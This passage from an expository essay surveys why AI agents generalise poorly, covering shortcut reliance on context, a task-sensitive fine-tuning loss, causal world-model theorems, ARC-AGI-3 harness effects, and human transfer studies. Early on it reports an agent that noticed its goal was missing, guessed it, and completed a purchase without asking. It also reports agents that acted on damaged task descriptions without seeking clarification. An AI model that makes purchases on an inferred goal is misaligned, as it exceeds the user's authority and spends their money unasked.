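The models acted more often when the context suggested an obvious next step. For instance, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe should open the safe, but one that has picked up the phone and not yet moved still has to choose a destination. The table shows the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's responses that were actions. The last two columns exclude unclear situations.

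| Environment | All situations | Context suggests a next step | A choice is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 81.3% | 99.7% | 28.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 36.7% | 60.2% | 1.8% |
| WebShop | 94.6% | 100% | 89.2% |

Acting without a task is sometimes reasonable. Looking inside a drawer may be useful whatever the user wants, and the earlier steps are evidence about the goal, since whoever took them knew the task. In one WebShop case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the goal was missing, saw that the previous step had selected grey curtains, and reasoned that the user must want grey, "otherwise why click it?" It then bought them. This was quite a good guess, but the agent could easily have asked, and the same reasoning would have led it to choose grey even if the earlier click had been a mistake.

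In a second experiment, closer to ordinary use, Liu and colleagues damaged the task descriptions instead of deleting them, and gave the full task to any agent that asked a relevant question. In ALFWorld, they cut the descriptions down to keywords, such as "kettle shelf". GPT-5.6-Sol never asked a question and still succeeded in 90% of episodes, against 94.7% with the full descriptions, so it was mostly right not to ask. In ScienceWorld, they removed details such as which result belongs in which coloured box, and the model's success rate fell from 84% to 52%. It had asked nothing in 59 of the 62 episodes where it succeeded with the full description but failed with the damaged one, though it could have recovered most of the missing rules by asking.

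### What changes during fine-tuning

These tests show that current agents sometimes rely too much on context, but not that training caused this. To find out whether it did, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven smaller models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on recorded trajectories with complete task descriptions, and examined the models at several points during fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues first measured attention. As a language model produces each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns weights to the earlier tokens that determine how much information it takes from each. They averaged the weights from response tokens to task description tokens across all the model's layers and attention heads (the units that compute the weights). They used the same 500 prompts and responses throughout, so differences in the text could not explain any change. Over 800 training steps, attention to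 the task description generally fell and attention to the current observation rose. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, most heads gave the task description less weight at the end than at the start.

Attention weights alone are weak evidence of what a model uses. A token can have a large weight without changing the answer. Tokens after the task description can also carry information about it, so a model can still use the description while attending to it less, much as a practised cook can follow a recipe while looking at it less.

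The behavioural test is more convincing. Liu and colleagues kept the context of a recorded situation and substituted a complete new task for which the recorded action was wrong. For example, the recorded agent clicked on blue, and the new task asks for red. They replayed each of the 458 cases to make sure that the new task was still achievable, then counted how often the models took the old action anyway:

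| Model | ALFWorld, before and after | ScienceWorld, before and after | WebShop, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations. Part of the rise may come from models learning the command format, because untrained models often fail to produce a valid command, and Liu and colleagues counted those failures as not repeating the old action. But the rate kept rising in the same 20 combinations after step 20, when the models had probably learned most of the format. It also rose when Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on all three environments together.

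Fine-tuning weakened the connection between task and action, which is hard to explain if agents simply lack the ability to connect the two. The result fits an earlier finding by Gu and colleagues, whose fine-tuned shopping agent did far worse than GPT-3.5 once they renamed the tools.

Training the model to restate the task didn't fix the problem. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write demonstrations in which every response began by repeating the task, and trained Qwen3-8B on them. This is the model that correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe and then put one in a drawer, as the recorded agent had done under the old task. The replay showed that when the model was at the drawer with the first phone, it could still have completed the task in seven actions: go to the safe, open it, put the phone in, go to the shelf, take the second phone, return, and put that in too. A model can reach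 a low loss by copying the task from the top of the prompt and predicting the action from the scene, without connecting the two.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on Qwen3-4B, the only model trained this way. After 200 updates, it repeated the old action in 34.8% of WebShop responses, up from 10.0%, and in 12.6% of ALFWorld responses, up from 1.4%. All these models are small, and each learned from narrow data. Companies train frontier models on far more varied data, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

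### A loss that depends on the task

If the trouble is that the ordinary loss can be low without the task having any influence, an obvious remedy is to add a term that measures that influence. Liu and colleagues call theirs *Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood*, or TPNLL. For each training example they pick a different but similarly worded task from the training set, and leave the context and the recorded response as they were. They then compute

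$$\rho=\frac{L_{\text{rep}}}{L_{\text{src}}+\epsilon}$$

- $L_{\text{src}}$ is the average loss per token on the recorded response when the prompt contains the original task.
- $L_{\text{rep}}$ is the loss on the same response when the prompt contains the replacement task.
- $\epsilon$ is a tiny number, 0.00001, that prevents division by zero.

A model that ignores the task finds the response equally likely in both cases, so its ratio is about 1. A higher ratio means that the response is harder to predict under the wrong task. The full loss for a batch of $B$ examples is

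$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\max\left\{\log\frac{\rho_{\text{start},i}}{\rho_{\text{now},i}},\ 0\right\}$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary imitation loss, $\rho_{\text{start}}$ is the ratio for a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and $\rho_{\text{now}}$ is the ratio for the current model. The weight $\lambda$, set to 0.3, controls how much the extra term counts. Because of the maximum with zero, the extra term penalizes the model only if $\rho_{\text{now}}$ is below $\rho_{\text{start}}$.

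For example, suppose a response initially has a loss of 1.0 under the original task and 1.5 under the replacement, so $\rho_{\text{start}}$ is 1.5. Training lowers these losses to 0.4 and 0.5. The model has become better at predicting the response, but the ratio has fallen to 1.25, so the example adds a penalty of $0.3\times\log(1.5/1.25)$, or about 0.055, to the loss before averaging over the batch. If the loss under the replacement had fallen only to 0.6, the ratio would still be 1.5 and there would be no penalty.

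Liu and colleagues tested the models on kinds of task or product left out of training. Averaged over the three environments, TPNLL raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 42.5% to 47.6%, Qwen3-14B from 47.1% to 52.6% and Llama-3.1-8B from 36.8% to 40.1%. The gains are useful but not huge, and with three training runs per method, some of the differences in single environments are small enough to be noise. The choice of replacement task mattered in ScienceWorld, where Qwen3-8B succeeded 25.4% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning, 32.3% with similar replacements and 24.7% with random ones. The recorded response is probably so unlikely under an unrelated task that the model learns nothing from the comparison.

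They also adapted the idea to reinforcement learning by making some of the model's below-average responses less probable under a similar task as well. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 46.7% to 59.4% on held-out ALFWorld tasks and by about four points in each of the other two environments. The model still repeated the old action in 28.4% of WebShop responses after a change of task, compared with 34.8% without the extra term.

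TPNLL protects only the connection between the task description and the response. It would not help with the phone company's new rule about balances, because there the task stays the same and the environment changes. It also never shows the model the right action for the replacement task.

### Why reinforcement learning can teach an agent to repeat itself

Reinforcement learning should in principle be less prone to shortcuts than imitation. A car that brakes only when its brake light is on will crash in training and be corrected. But an agent still trains on a limited set of situations, and once it has mastered them, it makes no more mistakes for training to correct.

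Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show the consequence with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses what it is until it gets it right, losing a point for each wrong guess. An agent trained with a standard learning algorithm learned to name the training pictures correctly on the first guess. On a new picture, it either guessed correctly straight away or kept repeating the same wrong answer. An agent that tried its guesses in order, from most to least confident, scored the same in training and better on new pictures.

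The best policy for new situations therefore has to take account of the agent's own uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues express this by turning the problem into a partially observable one, even if the agent can see everything on the screen. Limited training data $D$ are compatible with many different MDPs. At the start of each episode, imagine that someone draws one of them, $M$, according to how probable it is given the data, and doesn't reveal which. The agent sees the state but doesn't know which rules are in force. They call this an *epistemic POMDP*, and a policy's value in it is

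$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ if $M$ is the true problem. If the agent's prior beliefs are correct, this average equals the return to expect in the test.

In the simplest case, exactly one of two options, A and B, is correct, and the agent has two tries and believes with probability 0.6 that A is correct. Choosing A twice succeeds 60% of the time. Choosing A and then switching to B after a failure always succeeds, because the failure has ruled A out. An agent with no memory can't switch deliberately, but it can choose at random. If it picks A with probability $q$ on each try, it succeeds with probability $0.4+1.2q-q^2$. This is highest at $q=0.6$, where it reaches 76%, which is better than always choosing A but worse than remembering the failure and switching.

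None of this shows up in training. Once the agent knows that the answer to a familiar picture is A, choosing A first always works, so what it would have done if A had failed does not affect its reward. As with imitation, training therefore does not favor an agent that would switch over one that would not.

Repeating a failed action can also be right if the failure is only weak evidence that the action is wrong. Suppose that one of two options, A and B, is correct and works 20% of the time, while the other never works. If the agent initially gives A a 0.6 probability of being correct, one failure lowers that to about 0.55, so A is still the better choice. Trying A twice succeeds 21.6% of the time, compared with 20% for trying A and then B. Reloading an unreliable web page may therefore be sensible, but repeatedly trying to write to a read-only directory is not.

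Training sometimes favours a policy that works worse in new settings. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so peeking is worse in all of them. But if it misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, it should have learned to peek.

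To act on this, they trained four linked policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels, with a penalty for disagreeing with the group. In new levels, the combined policy may still choose an action if any of the four favours it. With 200 training levels, it beat a standard algorithm in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard algorithm's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of the random policy it had started from, while the linked policies avoided this decline. Experiments with the game CoinRun have shown that training on more levels also reduces the uncertainty itself.

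These small networks had no memory of the episode. A language-model agent has its failed attempts in its context, so it can rule them out. Whether it does depends on what its training rewarded. Singh and colleagues found that some agents in altered terminals kept repeating failed actions.

### What a robust agent must have learned

If shortcuts fail when circumstances change, an agent that succeeds through enough changes can't be relying on them. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a formal version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They describe the environment as a network of variables in which some cause others. A shift is an *intervention* on this network, such as fixing the value of a variable. The agent's *regret* is how far the expected utility of its policy falls below that of the best policy. If an agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every shift in a large set,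 an approximate causal model of the environment can be reconstructed from the agent's choices alone. The model's probabilities are exact when $\delta$ is zero, and their errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ while it is small.

A bet shows how the reconstruction works. An agent bets on whether a door is locked or open and wins if it is right. The door is normally locked with an unknown probability $p$, which is less than one half. The agent then learns that someone will lock the door with probability $q$ and otherwise leave it alone. The door is now locked with probability $q+(1-q)p$, and a perfect agent changes its bet from "open" to "locked" when this passes one half. If it changes at $q=0.2$, then $p$ must be 0.375, which we can work out without looking inside the agent. Richens and Everitt's proof applies the same method to one variable after another, working back through everything that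 affects the utility.

If we add a lamp that lights up whenever the door is locked, an agent can't tell just by watching which controls the other, since they always agree. But if someone switches the lamp on by hand, an agent that bets according to the lamp will lose money, while one that knows the lock controls the lamp will ignore it. Low regret under both kinds of shift requires the agent to distinguish cause from effect, which the network that watched the brake light failed to do.

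The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent has low regret under every *local* intervention on the environment's variables, and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. Richens and Everitt call this an *unmediated* task. It covers bets and diagnoses but excludes most of what agents do.
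- The best policy depends on the state of the environment, so no single policy is right whatever happens.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions, in which a variable matters but never affects the expected utility.

The agent is also told which shift has occurred. Adapting to a hidden shift is harder and requires all the knowledge that adapting to an announced one does, so telling the agent does not weaken the argument.

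Later work has relaxed most of the conditions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions change their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about new goals in an environment that stays the same. They consider goals made up of as many as $n$ steps to complete in order, and an agent whose chance of achieving any such goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. From its choices one can estimate the probability $P$ of any transition with an error of at most

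$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a move works half the time and the agent reaches 80% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.11. With goals of up to 501 steps, it is at most 0.035. There is no such guarantee for agents that optimize only for the next step, and they don't need a model of the world. The theorem also assumes the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover even the corridor with the key, where the agent can't put the key back.

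Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that the conclusion still holds for agents that act randomly or see only part of the state, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumed good performance on average rather than on every goal, which is more realistic. Nayebi also stresses that an agent need only represent the distinctions that its tasks test, so an agent whose tasks never depend on unpaid balances can do well without representing them.

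A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects to the phrase "world model". The 2024 theorem establishes that an outsider can recover a causal model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent contains a separate component representing the world, which it consults when it decides. The correction is fair but matters less here, because an agent that behaves as if it knew the causes will cope with the changes however it stores that knowledge.

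The more serious limitation for anyone building such an agent is that the theorem assumes one that already copes with every shift in the set. It gives no method for training one, and Richens and Everitt say that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't mean that training will produce it. If the lamp and the lock agreed in every training example and nothing else distinguishes them, no algorithm can work out from those examples which one to rely on. The agent has to switch on the lamp itself, see someone else do so, or get the fact that lamps don't lock doors from another source. A language model's training text usually supplies that fact, but the model may not act on what it has learned. The fine-tuned model that put the phone in the drawer had just written down where the phone belonged.

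## The view that agents can abstract but lose what they learn

The third explanation is that models can work out which relations a procedure depends on, but the harness loses the result before they can reuse it. Suppose the phone company's agent tries to close an account, gets an error and works out that an unpaid balance is blocking the cancellation. If the harness then deletes the agent's reasoning, or opens a fresh conversation for the next customer, the agent will repeat the mistake, and in the logs it will look like an agent that can't learn.

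The best evidence comes from Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 games, because several teams have run the same models on them with different harnesses.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of 135 short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, and tried to avoid similarities with existing games. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player should have learned earlier, so players can't complete many levels by luck.

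The foundation published 25 of the games. It uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 fully private for a competition. The private games are harder and have mostly different mechanics, so an agent's score on the public set is a poor predictor of how it would do on the others.

Like Chollet's measure of intelligence, the scoring rewards efficiency. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the agent needs $a_l$, the level earns

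$$S_l=\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

An unfinished level scores zero. An agent that beats the baseline gets a small bonus, but no game can score above 100%. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and the final score is the average over all games.

An agent that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%. An agent that matches the baseline on the first two levels of a six-level game and then gets stuck scores 3/21, or about 14%. A score of 40% could come from an agent that finishes every level with about 1.6 times the baseline's actions, or from one that gets a perfect score on 40% of the games and zero on the rest.

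To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it ranked the people who completed it by number of actions and used the middle person's count (the third of five, for example). A score of 100% is therefore demanding, because it means keeping up with people who completed the level, and many testers did not. However, only moves in the game count, so an agent can think for an hour or run a thousand simulations between two moves without losing points.

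### Three ways to lose

In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. Two newer models scored lower, GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, examined 160 of the two newer models' runs on the public games to find out why they scored so low. AI tools compared the models' reasoning with a winning strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

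Most often, a model identified what an action did but never formed a general rule. In the game cd82, the player must turn a bucket the right way and then dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus found how to turn the bucket by its fourth move and how to dip it by its sixth, but it never combined the two.

The models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew. In ls20, the player alters a symbol until it matches a target. GPT-5.5 took it for Breakout, in which the player breaks bricks with a ball, and wasted its moves as a result.

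Sometimes a model won a level without learning how the game worked. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that this mistake didn't matter. The second level required the real mechanic, which involves matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

All of these cases are consistent with the view that agents lack abstraction, but forgetting could also explain some of them. In ar25, a game about mirror images, GPT-5.5 correctly named the mirror effect and then went back to wondering whether it was playing Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi. The ka59 case is harder to explain by forgetting, because Opus had the wrong theory from the start and a better memory would have preserved the mistake.

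### Keeping the model's own reasoning

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. The low scores puzzled OpenAI because the model had recently solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to test every model.

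Before each move, a reasoning model writes reasoning that the user doesn't see. The standard harness deleted this reasoning after every move. Sol's context still included its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 grids fit. An agent that needs 37 actions for the first level, as Opus did in ka59, will soon lose the record of how it won. Once the harness drops a failed attempt, the agent is no better off than the memoryless guesser in the previous section, which could not deliberately switch to another answer.

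OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. *Compaction* replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

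Neither setting contains information about the games, so the improved score is good evidence that the harness had been discarding something useful. We can't tell which setting mattered more, because OpenAI reported only their combined effect. The score was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

The model may also be partly at fault. The standard prompt includes the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." A person who knew they would forget everything except what they wrote down would write down the rules of the game. Sol could have done the same but apparently recorded too little. OpenAI says Sol had little practice working without its earlier reasoning because it trains its models with that reasoning retained. If so, the standard harness was itself a change of circumstances, and Sol adapted badly even though the prompt had announced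 the change.

Chollet accepted OpenAI's settings. The Decoder reported that he considers general-purpose settings fair if they are open to every user, nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3, and the tester reports them along with the cost. The Decoder also compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison unfairly favors Sol, because ARC Prize's official scores, including Opus 5's, come from the harder semi-private games.

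### Writing the rules as a program

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, gave models much more help. Their harness, also called Schema, has the model write down what it believes about a game as a program $P$ that predicts what the next move will do:

$$(\hat{o}_{t+1},\,z_{t+1})=P(z_t,\,o_t,\,a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent sees at step $t$, $a_t$ is its action, and $z_t$ is whatever the program has to store, such as whether the player is holding a key. The output $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is a prediction of what the agent will see next.

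The harness runs the program on every move so far and reports each wrong prediction. The model then revises the program and tests it again. When the program fits the record, the model can use it to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, without using any moves in the real game. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and returns control to the model as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict.

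A program that fits the whole record can still be wrong. Suppose the agent in the corridor with the key and the door has always picked up the key first. A program in which the door opens only with the key will fit that record, even if the door has been unlocked all along. Schema lets the model plan experiments as well as winning moves, so the model could try the door without the key, but it has to propose that experiment itself.

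Several teams have now run GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning effort, on the public games:

| Harness | What the model has to work with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Its earlier reasoning, and summaries of older context | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | Lasting files for notes, and a computer to run programs on | 62.3% |
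| Schema | A program of the rules, tools for testing it and planning with it, and a check on every move | 96.7% |

Claude Fable 5 gained about as much, scoring 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and 99.2% with Schema. With Schema it finished all 25 games, using 57% as many actions as the baseline. The games included cd82, ls20 and ka59, the three that older models had failed at in May. Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models "do not lack the ability to understand unfamiliar environments" but need the right harness to use it.

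### What a higher score with the same weights shows

That conclusion rests on the fact that a harness doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers set by training. If the same weights score 13% in one harness and 97% in another, the model must already have had the ability.

As it stands, this argument would also credit models with abilities they lack. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recordings of human players. Any model would get that score with it, but nobody would conclude that the model could play. Whether a higher score reveals an ability depends on what the harness contributed.

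A harness can supply a strategy without containing any solutions. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses while seeing only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of a game called TR87 but stayed at 0% in another game, BP35. The foundation took this as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. That seems too strong, since TR87 was not one of the three games either, and the strategy evidently suited some new games but not others.

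Retained reasoning passes the test easily, because it gives the model only what the model itself has written. Schema is a harder case. The model works out the rules of each game, but the harness provides a good deal of scientific method: state the theory exactly, test it against all the evidence, and stop when a prediction fails. To measure what this was worth, Zeng and colleagues removed one part at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines:

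| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without testing the program on past moves | 62.3% |
| Without the planning tools | 59.2% |
| With the rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without checking each move against the prediction | 52.4% |

Every part helped, but none accounts for most of the score. Even the worst version beat the 45.4% that Opus 4.8 scored in Claude Code on all 25 games.

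In the game cn04, the player turns and moves pieces until their connectors pair up. The agent that kept its rules in prose repeatedly went back over the connection rules and needed 1,219 actions to finish the fifth level. With a program, the agent could list the possible arrangements and needed 279. This fits the view that agents lose what they learn, because the agent using prose had to keep re-establishing rules it had already considered.

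An agent can know a game's rules and still plan inefficiently. On the fifth level of ls20, an agent without the planning tools had a program that correctly predicted all 252 moves so far, yet it took 233 actions to finish, compared with 65 with the tools. Because the score squares the ratio of actions, such inefficiency greatly lowers the score and can look like a failure to understand the game.

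The biggest loss came from removing the check on each move. Without it, a plan continues even after the program's predictions stop matching the game. On the second level of ls20, the agent assumed that it could use each refuelling station more than once. It continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of actions came after a wrong prediction in the same plan. An agent that makes shorter plans and looks at the screen more often would need the check less, but something still has to determine when it stops to look. In Schema, the harness does this.

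### Whether the model needs the method

Rodionov (2026) tested more directly whether agents have to be given the method in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. He compared four versions of an agent in Codex, all with the same files and the same ability to run programs. The first had to keep a description of the game in words. The second also had to write the rules as a program. The third added prompts to simplify the program, and the fourth added tools for checking it against every recorded observation.

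With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the fourth version always scored highest, sometimes by a small margin, but used far more resources. The choice of model and the amount of reasoning often mattered more than the version. Requiring the agent to write a program didn't always help either. With GPT-5.5, the agent that only had to keep a description in words did better than the one that also had to maintain a program.

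GPT-5.6 Sol needed even less help. At the highest reasoning effort, the agent with the description in words completed all levels of the public games with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The version with all the additions scored about 99% with fewer than half the baseline's actions, and it also reached about 99% with somewhat less reasoning.

So Sol could find an effective method for itself, at least when it had plenty of time to think. It still had a workspace that lasted the whole game and an instruction to maintain a description of the rules. The instruction may matter a lot. Zeng and colleagues also ran Sol in Codex, where keeping notes was optional, and it finished only 15 of the 25 games. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so the instruction can't account for the whole gap, but a reminder to write down what it has learned is very little help for a harness to give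 a capable model.

These results all come from public games that had been available for months before Sol came out, and Rodionov draws no conclusion beyond them. Sol's training data may have included descriptions of the games. Sol probably hadn't memorised the solutions, or it would have scored more than 13.3% in the standard harness, but even vague familiarity could help an agent that has the chance to build on it.

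Schema has also done well outside ARC-AGI-3. Zeng and colleagues tried it with GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games of DiG-bench, which hide their rules behind short strings of letters, numbers and symbols. At medium reasoning effort, Schema raised wins from 11 to 19 and cut the lives lost from 96 to 34. At maximum effort, it raised wins from 19 to 21. Although only two more wins were possible, the smaller gain is consistent with Rodionov's pattern, in which models that can reason more have less need of a harness to organise their investigation.

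Weaker models may not benefit from elaborate harnesses. Tufa Labs won a prize in the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and a light harness that drops the oldest messages. According to ARC Prize, the team found that its hand-built tools made the results worse, and it credited its progress to better base models and to letting the model see images.

### GPT-6 Astra and its notes

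The strongest test so far came in September, when ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives results for two harnesses. The standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other, which ARC Prize calls a *provider adapter*, contains no method for playing games but preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had recommended in July.

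| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

This supports the harness view better than the earlier results, because the games were not public and the adapter added only memory. Extra reasoning helped a lot in the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. That makes sense if the model was spending much of its effort recovering what it had already worked out. The high-effort run with the adapter cost about $19,000, while the maximum-effort run with the standard harness cost about $26,000.

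The adapter probably helped mainly by keeping what the agent had seen and done, and the rest of the conversation, rather than its private reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points to another row of ARC Prize's results, in which Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and with reasoning effort set to "none". That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve.

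Constantin also warns against a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Astra used the adapter and Sol used the standard harness. With the standard harness on the same set, Astra scored 62.7%. The harness can't explain that improvement over Sol, because it gave both models the same opportunity to keep notes. Astra may understand the games better, choose better what to write down, or both. Either way, the memory problem that OpenAI identified in July was partly a weakness of the model, and within two months a newer model had overcome much of it.

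Other models have since caught up. On 22 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The column appears to mix harnesses, since it gives GPT-6's score with an adapter and GPT-5.6's score with the standard harness, so small differences between models mean little. But some models are far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the second version of Chollet's puzzles and 2.6% on the third. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.8%. These figures don't show how much a better harness would help such models, but being good at inferring a rule from given examples is clearly not enough to play the games well.

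ARC Prize reports that Astra described the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. In a game called s5i5, for instance, it recorded the current level, the orientation of a hub, the lengths of the moving parts and what each control did. It finished 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median human tester.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" to see an OpenAI product create and manipulate symbolic models of the world. Astra's notes are the kind of lasting record he thinks a reliable agent needs. They support his claim that neural networks can't provide one by themselves less well. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, a neural network wrote the notes, and Marcus complains that OpenAI has revealed little about how the system works. In the standard harness, a model also has reason to write compactly,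 since it loses whatever it leaves out. Rodionov's results suggest that the format matters less than Marcus might expect, because Sol did very well with rules in ordinary words.

Marcus and the defenders of the harness view could agree on most of this. A model that writes an accurate account of an unfamiliar game, then uses it to finish in fewer moves than most people, has abstracted something, whatever machinery it used. Marcus asks how robust the ability is, and calls this "THE key question". ARC Prize also doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals, unlike most of the real world.

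Memory may be less useful elsewhere than it appears in a game with fixed rules. In such a game, a correct note stays correct, so an agent is unlikely to do worse by keeping more of its past. The phone company's agent might have an accurate note that it can cancel any open account at once. If the company then changes its rule about unpaid balances, a harness that preserves the note will lead the agent to repeat the same mistake with every customer, unless something prompts it to compare the note with what happens.

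## The view that people also depend on surface resemblance

People also overlook a method they know because a new problem looks different, and they keep using a practised method when a better one is available. The fourth explanation is that agents share these weaknesses. If so, it is unfair to compare an agent with an ideal person who always recognizes the underlying problem whatever its details.

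Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments with students. A person may never think of the relevant earlier case (a failure of *retrieval*), or may think of it but not work out how it fits the new problem (a failure of *application*).

### Practice that stays where it was

Around 1900, many educators believed that studying a hard subject such as Latin strengthened the mind in general. *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) tested whether practice at one task improves performance at closely related ones. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after every guess. In another, they practised marking every word on a page that contained both an "e" and an "s".

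People got better at judging the rectangles, but all except one improved less on other shapes. The exception had noticed a tendency to guess too low and corrected for it on every shape. Even among rectangles, the learning was uneven. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and only 3.1 for an area of 42. With about ten guesses at each size, a single jump like that could be luck. But Thorndike and Woodworth examined six series of guesses, and in four of them such jumps were too large or too frequent to be chance.

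They concluded that practice on one task improves another only to the extent that the two share "identical elements". But judging sizes by eye is very different from solving problems, because it involves hardly any principle that a person could carry over. The one person who found such a principle did carry it over.

### The fortress and the tumour

The best-known experiments on transfer between problems use a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has a ray that can destroy a patient's stomach tumour. At full strength, the ray would also destroy the healthy tissue it passes through, and at low strength it would harm neither the tissue nor the tumour. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

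In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) first gave people a story with the same solution. A general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Mines on the roads would blow up a large force but let small groups through, so the general sends small groups down different roads to arrive at the same time.

The table shows how many people then proposed converging rays, including those who left out part of the solution.

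| What people had read | Hint that a story might help? | Proposed converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | No | 8% of 50 |
| A general who stages a parade | Yes | 49% of 45 |
| The general who attacks the fortress | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| The attack story and two unrelated ones, from memory | No | 20% of 15 |
| The attack story and two unrelated ones, from memory | Yes | 92% of 12 |

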